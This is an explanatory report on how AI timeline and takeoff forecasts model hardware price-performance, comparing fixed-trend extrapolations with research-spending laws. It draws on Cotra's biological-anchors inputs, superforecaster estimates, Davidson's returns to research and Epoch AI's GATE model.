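# Exogenous and endogenous hardware progress in AI timeline and takeoff models

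## What hardware progress is and how a forecast can treat it

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), hardware progress means growth in the amount of computation that a dollar of computing hardware buys. Developers train AI systems by running vast numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and more computation has generally produced more capable systems. Forecasters therefore have to make an assumption about how cheap computation will become. They use timeline models to estimate the year in which AI will reach some milestone, such as performing all the cognitive work that people now do. They use takeoff models to estimate takeoff speed, the time AI takes to go from automating a modest share of that work to automating all of it.

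Some forecasters treat hardware progress as exogenous, meaning that it depends only on the date. Others treat it as endogenous, so that it depends on other quantities in the model, such as research spending, economic output or the labour of AI systems. Either treatment can reproduce the same past, so the choice matters mainly for futures that depart from it, for example if AI designs the chips or governments stop the largest training runs.

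### Computation, its price and its quantity

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Forecasters count computation, or "compute", in FLOP, and price-performance is the number of FLOP that a dollar of hardware buys. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a price of about $30,000 and a speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Running continuously, the chip would perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, or about 10¹⁸ for each dollar of its price. If it lasts three years and does useful arithmetic for a third of that time, a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP over the chip's life, excluding the cost of electricity and buildings.

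The price of a chip is a poor guide to the price of computation. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and its successor in 2022 cost $34,000, yet according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the newer chip performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A chip's price includes the seller's profit, so margins also affect FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI says Nvidia's relatively high margins give its chips lower price-performance than some specialised rivals. FLOP per dollar can therefore rise because engineers design a better chip or because a seller cuts its margin, and a shortage can hold it down even as chip designs improve.

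Better algorithms also stretch a budget. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, so an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the FLOP doubles the effective compute of every chip. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the effective compute of the largest training run into three terms:

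effective compute of a training run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, training a system with 10²⁶ FLOP, and each term then grows for a year at roughly its recent rate. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* gives growth of 1.49 times a year for chip performance per dollar and 3.5 times a year for training cost. For algorithms, a doubling every year is within the range cited in Epoch AI's *GATE*, where the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months.

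| Term | At the start | A year later | Growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 2 | 2× | 0.301 |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 1.49 × 10¹⁸ | 1.49× | 0.173 |
| Dollars spent | $100 million | $350 million | 3.5× | 0.544 |
| Effective compute | 10²⁶ | 1.04 × 10²⁷ | 10.4× | 1.018 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the first three figures in the last column add up to the fourth. Percentage gains compound, so growth of 100%, 49% and 250% makes 943% in total.

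Excluding algorithmic progress, physical compute in the example grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI finds for frontier language models since 2020. The comparison is rough because the price-performance figure starts in 2023, but it gives a fair idea of the proportions. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the growth in physical compute, and bigger budgets account for the rest. Budgets cannot grow faster than the economy forever, so price-performance accounts for a larger share of the growth in a forecast that runs for decades.

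If FLOP per dollar had not changed, the laboratory would still have had 3.5 times as much physical compute, because it bought more chips. Global growth in compute can be divided the same way. In Epoch AI's sales data, inflation-adjusted spending on AI chips rose from about $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to about $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 1.56. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.8 over the same year. Quarterly sales of computing capacity therefore grew by a factor of 2.8. Price-performance accounted for a little more than half of that growth, again on a logarithmic scale.

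Those sales feed the compute stock, the total capacity installed at a given time. A better chip design raises the FLOP per dollar of new purchases only, while a better algorithm improves the output of every chip already running. Epoch AI includes this difference in the equations of *GATE*. The stock can keep growing for years after price-performance stops improving, as long as factories ship new capacity faster than the old wears out. More spending does not always produce more chips, however. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, identifies chip production as a binding constraint on the build-up of compute in 2026, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A forecast that mentions only "compute growth" may be about the price of computation, the number of chips or both, so it helps to find out which before comparing it with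 another forecast.

### Four grades of dependence

A forecast can treat hardware progress in several ways between a trend line and a full model of the economy. This report distinguishes four of them by how the model's FLOP per dollar would change if funding for chip research were halved from 2030 onwards.

The simplest grade is the fixed trend, in which price-performance is a function of the date alone. The forecaster writes something like

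P(t) = P₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

where P(t) is FLOP per dollar in year t, P₀ is its value in the starting year t₀, and D is the doubling time in years. Halving the research budget changes nothing, since no budget appears in the formula. The curve need not be a pure exponential. In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors forecast, which drew on comparisons with biology to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, price-performance doubles every two and a half years and then levels off, as *Transformative AI and Compute* recounts. That is still exogenous, because only the date moves it.

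Forecasters still make this kind of assumption, often about total compute instead of its price. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of international pauses, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months regardless of what the laboratories do. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gets its median date by extrapolating compute growth and algorithmic progress at current rates. The model was partly meant to be simple, and it has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the more detailed model that prompted it.

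In the scripted-budget grade, price-performance responds to research spending, but the modeller sets the spending path by hand, for example at 5% growth a year. An equation then converts spending into improvement. It usually comes from a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research drives progress but each further gain takes more effort. If the modeller halves the budget in 2030, FLOP per dollar keeps rising, but more slowly. Nothing inside the model changes the budget, so if a forecaster models a ban on large training runs without editing the spending path, the model projects the same hardware progress as it would without the ban.

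The chosen-budget grade closes that gap by setting research spending inside the model, based on its expected return. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides income between consumption and several kinds of investment, including chip research, to maximise the present value of all future consumption. The test has to change here because the modeller cannot halve the budget directly, and must instead introduce something that makes research less worthwhile, such as a tax, a ban or disappointing AI. In Epoch AI's simulations with the model, investment runs well ahead of the value AI generates because investors anticipate the returns from later automation. By the same logic, news of a coming restriction could slow chip research before the restriction took effect.

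In the last grade, AI also does the research. Cheaper chips give more effective compute, which lets AI take over more of the tasks in chip research, and the extra research makes chips cheaper still. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes this loop. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* specifies that capital, labour, effective compute and a level of automation jointly produce hardware research. If human research budgets halved in such a model, AI labour could make up part of the loss, and how much would depend on how much of the work AI could already do. Whether the loop speeds up or slows to a stop depends on how quickly further gains get harder.

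Models do not always fit neatly into one grade. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has AI doing research but assumes how fast human investment rises. In Epoch AI's *GATE*, a planner chooses the research budget, but the input to chip research is money, with no separate count of human or AI researchers. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes both models as dividing hardware research into tasks for AI to automate, which fits the Full Takeoff Model better than it fits the equations in *GATE*.

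### Technology push and demand pull

Economists of innovation debated a similar choice long before AI timeline models existed. On the technology-push view, breakthroughs in science and engineering make new products possible, and markets follow. The demand-pull view holds that inventors direct their research towards whatever they expect to sell. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) explains that when people expect more future demand for a technology, a successful innovation promises a larger payoff, so firms invest more in finding one. In wind power, the paper's case study, the most important inventions did not follow this pattern. Inventors filed far fewer highly cited patents just as government policy was creating a multi-billion-dollar market.

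By the 1970s, a number of studies of individual firms had concluded that demand was the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg critically reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. The field then settled on the view that demand pull and technology push both matter, which is hard to dispute but of little help to a modeller. For computing, van den Ende and Dolfsma (2002), in *Technology Push, Demand Pull And The Shaping Of Technological Paradigms*, ask whether users would have adopted a machine earlier, at the prices of that earlier time. If so, demand already existed and the necessary knowledge was missing. They conclude that demand was the main enabler from 1900 to 1960 and that advances in knowledge became far more important afterwards. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, studied 307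 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012 and also found support for push, but none for pull, as a driver of growth and innovation. However, the study measures innovation by patents, which capture radical inventions better than the spread and use of a technology.

Of the four grades, the fixed trend most resembles technology push and the chosen budget most resembles demand pull. The scripted budget leans towards push, since buyers play no part in it. Research by AI systems adds push by supplying more researchers, and also adds pull if the modeller lets AI revenue pay for chip research. The resemblance between the fixed trend and technology push is limited, because evidence that knowledge led computing after 1960 does not show that knowledge advanced with time alone. The laboratories still needed funding.

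### The question a pause poses

A pause is a halt or cap on frontier AI training, voluntary or imposed. Its effect on chip prices depends on how the model treats hardware progress. With a fixed trend, chips keep getting cheaper at the old pace. With a scripted budget, the effect depends on the spending path the modeller specifies. With a chosen budget, it depends on how much of the expected payoff from better chips came from frontier training, and how much from running existing AI systems and from other uses that the pause doesn't affect. If AI also does the research, it also depends on whether the systems that exist when the pause begins can keep helping chip designers.

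Whether hardware progress is exogenous or endogenous affects the size of any hardware overhang, which is the computing capacity that builds up while a limit keeps it from being used for frontier training. This capacity allows a fast scale-up once the limit is lifted. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways in which AI progress increases its own inputs, including revenue, investment and research tools, and concludes that these feedback loops make a full catch-up after a pause less realistic.

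The assumption also affects whether a pause can last. In Gan's worked example, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Two years into a pause that both sides respect, the gap in capability has not changed, but installed compute has grown sixteenfold, and the rival could close the gap in under six months by breaking the agreement. If the pause slowed the growth of compute, the time the rival needs to catch up would shrink more slowly. But Gan's assumption is about the stock of compute, and a pause could affect that stock quite differently from the price of computation. Even if FLOP per dollar stopped improving when a pause began, existing factories could keep shipping chips of the same design, and a laboratory that resumed training three years later could have far more of them.

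## Extrapolating chip price-performance as a fixed trend

A forecaster who treats hardware progress as a fixed trend needs three numbers: how many FLOP a dollar buys in some starting year, how long that number takes to double, and the level at which it stops growing. In the 2020 biological-anchors report, Ajeya Cotra used 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, a doubling time of 2.5 years and a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. Forecasters often call the doubling time a price halving time, because a dollar buys twice as many FLOP when the price of each one halves.

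Cotra did not trust these numbers much. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the report, she described her quantitative estimates as "very much in flux". Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her view that the hardware prices were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates.

### From a rental price to a curve

Cotra took the price of computation from the cost of renting a V100, Nvidia's most advanced publicly available chip for most of 2020, at about $1 an hour. The V100 has a peak speed of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and Cotra assumed that a training run achieves about a third of the peak. A dollar therefore bought about

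1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 1/3 × 3,600 seconds = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Cotra's figure for 2025 corresponds to 10¹⁷ in 2020, followed by two doublings. The forecast starts in 2025 because she expected the compute in training runs to grow unusually fast until then and more slowly afterwards, according to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report.

Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years is a judgement between conflicting records. Price-performance growth from 2008 to 2018 pointed to a doubling time of about 3.5 years. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra considers this recent record more informative than older data and probably a sign of diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in the underlying technology, and Nvidia's new A100 looked more consistent with a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

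She also listed where the gains might come from, and *Transformative AI and Compute* recounts a list that multiplies out to about 144-fold over 20 years. More efficient transistors contribute a factor of 3. Chips designed for deep learning contribute a factor of 6, the largest single gain, but one that can happen only once. The remaining factor of 8 comes from three economic changes, each worth a factor of 2, that would follow if chip designs changed less often: chipmakers would spread their research costs over longer production runs, buyers would keep each chip for longer, and greater scale and specialisation would cut costs. A 144-fold gain in 20 years means a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the trend Cotra adopted.

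For the ceiling, Cotra used a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then flattens. A standard way to write it is

P(t) = P_max / [1 + (P_max/P₀ − 1) × 2^(−(t − t₀)/D)]

where P_max is the ceiling, and the starting value P₀, starting year t₀ and doubling time D are as before. With Cotra's inputs the ceiling is 2.5 million times the starting value, or about 21 doublings away. In this form, the curve reaches half its ceiling around 2078, and in 2050 it still lies within a tenth of a percent of a plain exponential.

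The forecast then multiplies FLOP per dollar by dollars spent and by algorithmic efficiency. For 2040, six doublings from 2025 give 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. Cotra thought an AI project might by then spend $100 billion on compute for one training run, up from $1 billion in 2025, which would buy 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Her halving times for the compute needed for a given result ranged from 2 to 3.5 years. With a three-year halving time, algorithms would become about a hundred times as efficient between 2020 and 2040, so the run would be equivalent to 2.6 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra compared totals like this with six estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI, with medians ranging from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

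Later forecasters kept this structure. For example, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also multiplies investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress. It replaces only the biological estimates of how much compute is needed.

### A thousandfold gain in 25 years or in 41

A thousandfold gain in FLOP per dollar takes about ten doublings, or 25 years at Cotra's doubling time of about 2.5 years. At 4.1 years per doubling, it takes about 41 years, so a gain expected in 2050 on Cotra's trend would arrive in 2066. Forecast dates for AI move by less than 16 years because AI progress also depends on spending and algorithms.

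The figure of 4.1 years comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 forecasters, including 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. It asked them for the lowest price of a billion FLOP per second on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Just over 30 superforecasters answered. Hadshar calculated a growth rate from their median answers for 2024 and 2050, so an error in either median affects the doubling time. The 90% interval runs from 2.6 to 7.5 years, and Cotra's estimate of 2.5 years falls just outside it.

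The superforecasters also started lower. Their median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, while Cotra had by 2022 raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. If both trends start from these values in 2025, Cotra's is 5.4 times higher at first and about 80 times higher by 2050, because it also grows faster.

Part of the disagreement arises because the tournament asked about retail prices at a chip's release, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she put at a factor of 2 to 3. She also counted gains specific to machine learning: a factor of about 3 from moving data around a chip more efficiently, and about 2 from switching to 8-bit numbers. For the longer run, she gave more weight to new technologies such as optical computing.

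Another part seems to be error. Many forecasters took their baseline from an outdated Wikipedia article, and some predicted future price-performance worse than that of chips already on sale. One team reported in its summary that five of its eight forecasters used faulty data. These errors are a good reason not to treat 4.1 years as an expert view of the chip industry.

The teams' written arguments are more useful than their numerical estimate. The teams cite physical limits, a war over Taiwan, weak demand for more efficient chips, and the possibility that advanced AI will make chips cheaper. The last two depend on how the rest of the forecast turns out, but in a fixed-trend model a forecaster can account for them only by adjusting the doubling time once, at the start.

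When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model, the probability that a developer could afford enough compute by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. Slower growth in spending caused the largest part of the drop, but the price trend also contributed heavily.

### Choices that change the slope and the level

The slope depends heavily on which years the forecaster fits. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, but only tenfold every 10 to 16 years over the last six to eight years. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found no particular sign that the slower rate had slowed further between 2011 and 2017. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, extends a historical rate of 1.35 times a year. The table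 converts these rates, and the 1.49 times a year that Epoch AI measures for recent AI chips, into doubling times and the time needed for a thousandfold gain.

| Trend | Source | Doubling time (years) | Thousandfold gain (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-century to 2015 | AI Impacts | 1.2 | 12 |
| FLOP per second per dollar since the 1940s | AI Impacts | 2.3 | 23 |
| Slower recent trend, 32-bit | AI Impacts | 3.0–4.8 | 30–48 |
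| Cotra's 2020 input | Hadshar | 2.5 | 25 |
| Superforecasters, 2024–2050 | Hadshar | 4.1 | 41 |
| Extrapolation at 1.35 times a year | AI 2027 | 2.3 | 23 |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 17 |

Some of the spread comes from number formats. Chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits for each number, and AI training tolerates the lower precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers throughout to compare old and new chips consistently, so it misses gains from faster, less precise formats. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists earlier estimates whose rates imply that price-performance doubles every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years in 16-bit, and every 1.8 years for fused 16-bit operations, which combine a multiplication and an addition in one step.

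Epoch AI's newer series multiplies each chip's operations per second by their precision in bits, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision shows no gain. This suits a long extrapolation better because designers can halve the number of bits only a few more times, and a trend that includes those gains will overstate the growth that can continue for decades.

Other choices mostly affect the level. One is whether to use purchase or rental prices. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* uses reported hardware prices, and its estimates of training cost are often about ten times lower than those from sources that use cloud rental prices. The ratio of achieved to peak speed also matters, since manufacturers' datasheets give peak speeds that real training runs do not reach. If a forecaster multiplies FLOP per dollar by a constant m, every point on the trend arrives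 earlier by

D × log₂(m) years

At a 2.5-year doubling time, a factor of ten is worth 8.3 years.

Cotra's 2022 corrections show the size of the effect. The A100, released just after her report, gave 2 to 3 times as much computation per dollar as the V100. Large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the rental price she had used, and training runs had begun to achieve about half of peak speed instead of a third. Taking the middle of each range gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4, which matches the rise in her 2025 figure from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. She had moved the whole price trend forward by about eight years without changing its slope. Most of these gains have limited room to recur. For example, a developer who already uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most double that share.

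The forecast also depends on whether the forecaster tracks the best chip or the average purchase. Google's TPU v6e offers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, about 2.6 times the average for AI chips sold in late 2025. However, Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so an outside buyer would probably get less performance per dollar.

A ceiling as high as Cotra's makes little difference for decades, but a lower one would matter much sooner. With a ceiling of 10²¹ FLOP per dollar and the same starting point and doubling time, the logistic curve is about 30% below Cotra's in 2050 and a factor of about 300 below it in 2075. Past prices give almost no information about where the ceiling is, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling looks like an exponential. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from physics and engineering, or guess it.

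### How the 2020 inputs have fared

Epoch AI's sales data imply that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. In 16-bit arithmetic, over a three-year life at a third of peak speed, this comes to about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Cotra's 2020 figure for 2025 was about a seventh of that, and her 2022 revision was about a third too high. The data cover only accelerators, whereas a rental price also pays for servers, electricity and buildings. Including those costs would lower the measured value, making the 2020 figure look less pessimistic and the 2022 figure more optimistic. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was about a quarter of the measured value. According to Hadshar, an Epoch AI estimate of price-performance in 2023 was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024.

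Chip price-performance has recently grown faster than Cotra assumed. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time means growth of 32% a year. Epoch AI's fitted rate for 2023 to 2025 is 49%, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, equivalent to doubling times between 1.4 and 2.3 years. However, the fit has only twelve quarterly points. Price-performance rose by just 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Fitting only the first period would have given a doubling time of about 12 years, compared with about one year for the second. The growth rate estimated from such a short series depends mostly on when one product generation replaced another.

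A comparison over a longer period gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over roughly nine years, that is a doubling every 1.7 years. Some of this gain may be one-time. If Cotra's factor of 3 from moving data less fell entirely within those nine years, the remaining twelvefold gain would mean a doubling every 2.5 years, which is her original figure. The recent data therefore do not show that 1.7 years is a better doubling time than 2.5 years for a forecast to 2050.

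*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecast's inputs with actual trends. It draws on John Crox's 2025 evaluation of Tom Davidson's takeoff model, an evaluation that used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson both came close on spending and FLOP per dollar but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65. Replacing 32% annual growth in price-performance with 49% over the same period changes the total by a factor of only 1.8.

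This result supports the price trend, but the test is limited because five years covers only two doublings at Cotra's rate. She projects ten more between 2025 and 2050, and the ceiling has no visible effect until after 2050.

The retrospective also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who argued that the model was overconfident because it used single, unchanging values for inputs such as the price halving time instead of distributions that change over time. The range of doubling times in the table supports his criticism. A forecaster can fix this problem by drawing the doubling time at random in each run of the model, which widens the range of forecast dates. Price-performance would still be exogenous, since within each run it would depend only on the date.

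### The case for a trend line and the premise behind it

A fixed trend has few parameters, and their effects are easy to see. A model of chip research has to estimate more quantities from the same few decades of data, which creates more room for error. The trend also has an unusually good historical record. Computing power per dollar grew fairly evenly for a quarter of a century before the slowdown that AI Impacts found. The longer record spans mechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so forecasters could extend the trend without knowing which technology would come next. The tournament gives some further support for extrapolation. Its participants wrote pages of reasons for and against cheaper chips, and many of them would have done better by extending a line from correct current prices.

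The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole forecast rested on the assumption that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would continue. The retrospective replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down. This reply is fair for a forecast that ends within a few years, but much weaker for one that runs to 2050 or 2100, where most of the growth in physical compute has to come from cheaper chips.

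Chips improve because engineers work on them, and the research budgets for that work grew for most of the period the trend is drawn from. Extending the trend therefore assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing as it did before. This assumption is hard to test with past prices because research spending and chip output rose together over time.

Cotra's inputs show how a forecast can break the premise without changing its price curve. She capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, which she assumed would grow at 3% a year. If that economy is the United States, with output of about $21 trillion in 2020, spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025 reaches the cap in the early 2040s. Growth in the largest training budgets then drops from 41% a year to 3%, but FLOP per dollar still doubles every 2.5 years for another three decades.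 Other buyers might keep chip research growing during the slowdown, but nothing in the forecast indicates that they would.

Recent growth in spending raises the opposite problem. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Two more increases of that size would bring it to about $15 trillion a quarter, more than the output of the United States. Spending growth will therefore have to slow. A forecaster who extends the 1.7-year doubling time past that point needs a reason to think chip research will not slow as well.

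## Making price-performance depend on research spending

A forecaster who expects research spending to depart from its past trend needs an equation relating that spending to FLOP per dollar. The usual choice is one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the productivity of whole economies. Others have since applied it to single technologies such as crops, medicines and computer chips. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the ways of fitting it to data. Tom Davidson uses one version in his takeoff model, and Epoch AI uses another in *GATE*. Both versions draw on the same estimate of the returns to chip research, but they give very different results when spending accelerates.

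### The law and its steady state

In the notation of *GATE*, the law is

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where H is price-performance and I is annual research spending. The growth rates here are continuous ones, so 27.5% a year compounds to 32% over twelve months, or a doubling every two and a half years.

The parallelisation exponent λ determines how much research speeds up when its budget rises. Doubling the budget doubles the growth rate of H if λ is 1, but raises it by only 32% if λ is 0.4. λ is below 1 when research is hard to split among more people, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

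The difficulty exponent φ determines how much harder further gains become. Each doubling of H multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−φ), so if φ is positive, a given budget produces slower growth as chips improve. A negative φ means that past gains make the next ones easier. The constant θ sets the scale, and a modeller normally chooses it to make the equation match the growth rate in the starting year.

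If both exponents are zero, the growth rate is θ regardless of research spending. This makes the fixed trend a special case of the law, so a forecaster can check whether the data rule it out.

Suppose that spending grows at a constant rate and that H has also settled into constant growth. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. Taking logarithms of the right side and differentiating gives

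0 = −φ × (growth of H) + λ × (growth of I)

growth of H = (λ/φ) × (growth of I)

The ratio λ/φ is r, the returns to hardware research. If r is 5, spending that grows at 4% a year sustains 20% annual growth in FLOP per dollar. This sustained rate does not depend on the size of the budget. Doubling the budget once permanently raises the level of price-performance, but growth eventually falls back to its old rate.

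If research spending stays constant, the growth rate of H falls toward zero but never reaches it. Research problems get harder each year, so with the same effort, each doubling of H takes longer than the last. If growth starts at g₀, then after t years of constant spending it is g₀/(1 + φg₀t). Starting from 27.5%, growth halves after 19 years if φ is 0.19 and after 47 years if φ is 0.077.

The equation also has an exact solution, which Erdil and colleagues derive. In the present notation it is

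H(t)^φ = H(0)^φ + φθ × (total of I^λ from year 0 to year t)

Price-performance therefore depends on accumulated research, including research from decades ago. When λ is 1, accumulated research equals total research spending to date. Once that total is large, each doubling of it produces 1/φ doublings of H.

Notation and sign conventions differ between papers. Erdil and colleagues write β where Epoch AI writes φ. Davidson follows an older convention in which r equals 1/(1 − φ), so his φ is one minus Epoch AI's φ.

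### Davidson's estimates of the returns

Davidson (2023), in the full *Takeoff speeds report*, estimated r by dividing the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. He took the spending data from a series on semiconductor research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which measures how much research it takes to sustain progress in several fields. That paper divides spending by researchers' wages to approximate the number of researchers. Davidson kept the figures in inflation-adjusted dollars, so his r measures the return to research spending rather than to the number of researchers. He extended the series beyond 2015 at the recent growth rate of research budgets.

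He read price-performance values for 1970, 2008 and 2018 from an appendix to Cotra's biological-anchors report. He made a separate estimate for graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that dominates AI training, using price-performance data that Epoch AI had collected.

| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar (per year) | Growth of cumulative spending (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
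| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| GPUs, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson's median estimate for the current value of r is 5.2, which implies that each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research money than the last. This is a very good return compared with other research. Erdil and colleagues report that Bloom's team found an r of about 0.32 for the productivity of the whole US economy.

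If r were constant, it would be the same in every row of the table. With r at 7.1 throughout, the slower growth of cumulative spending after 2008 would have cut the growth of FLOP per dollar from 61% to about 38% a year. Growth actually fell to 23%, so the law accounts for roughly 60% of the slowdown, and the rest shows up as a lower r. Davidson counts this partial success as some reason to prefer the law to a plain trend, which predicts no slowdown. That seems fair, although two periods are a weak test. The last two rows have the same growth in spending, so the difference between their r values, 4.3 and 5.2, comes entirely from the price-performance data.

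The law also led Davidson to expect a further slowdown in the 2020s, because cumulative spending was growing at about 6% a year and heading towards 4%. Epoch AI's sales data for 2023 to 2025 so far show a speed-up instead, though they cover less than three years. Davidson had allowed for this, writing that if the relevant input is research on AI chips alone, its cumulative total might well grow faster in the near future than in the recent past.

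### Why faster spending takes years to work

Real spending on hardware research grew about 4% a year from 2000 to 2020. Davidson expects it to grow about 17% a year once governments and large companies "wake up", his term for recognising how much advanced AI could be worth. He bases the figure on loose precedents. US defence research spending grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research spending grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, raised its research budget by 17% a year from 2016 to 2021. Nvidia raised its budget by 19% a year, and the chip manufacturer TSMC by only 4 to 5%. Davidson would be surprised by a figure below 8% or above 35%.

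Multiplying 17% by 5.2 gives 88% annual growth in FLOP per dollar, a doubling about every nine months. But r applies to cumulative spending, which responds slowly to changes in the annual budget. Suppose the industry has spent $1,000 billion on research over its history and spends another $50 billion this year, increasing the total by 5%. If next year's budget rises by 17% instead of 4%, it will be $58.5 billion instead of $52 billion. The total will then grow by 5.6% instead of 5.0%, so the faster budget growth has little effect at first.

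| Years after annual spending switches to 17% growth | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar at r = 5.2 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 26% | 32 months |
| 5 | 8.4% | 44% | 19 months |
| 10 | 11.8% | 61% | 14 months |
| 15 | 14.3% | 74% | 11 months |
| 20 | 15.7% | 82% | 10 months |

In Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, growth in cumulative spending likewise passes 10% only after about eight years. The summary's median estimate for takeoff, from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, is about three years. If budgets start growing faster only when takeoff begins, human spending adds little hardware progress before takeoff ends, so most of any acceleration has to come from AI doing part of the research.

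This result depends on the budget growing smoothly. If the industry doubled its spending to $100 billion in a single year, the total would grow by 10% at once, without the eight-year wait. Davidson considers such a jump plausible and worries that leaving it out makes his forecast too slow, but he doubts the field could use so much new money productively.

Spending also cannot grow at 17% a year forever. The *Takeoff speeds report* caps it at about $2.5 trillion a year, roughly 35 times its level at the time, which allows about 20 years of growth at that rate. A note to the summary gives a lower cap of 1% of world output.

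### The settings in GATE

Epoch AI applies the law year by year in *GATE*, with the following defaults for hardware.

| Quantity | Default | Range for users | Origin of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting H (FLOP per year per dollar) | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | Speed and price of Nvidia's H100 |
| Ceiling on H (same unit) | 10²³ | 10²¹ to 10²⁵ | Energy limits of current chip technology |
| Starting research spending (per year) | $100 billion | $10 billion to $1 trillion | Five companies' budgets, extrapolated |
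| λ | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | Data on a chess program, times a conversion factor |
| φ | 0.0769 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.4 divided by Davidson's 5.2 |
| θ | 0.192 | 0.001 to 1,000 | Solved from initial growth of 27.5% a year |

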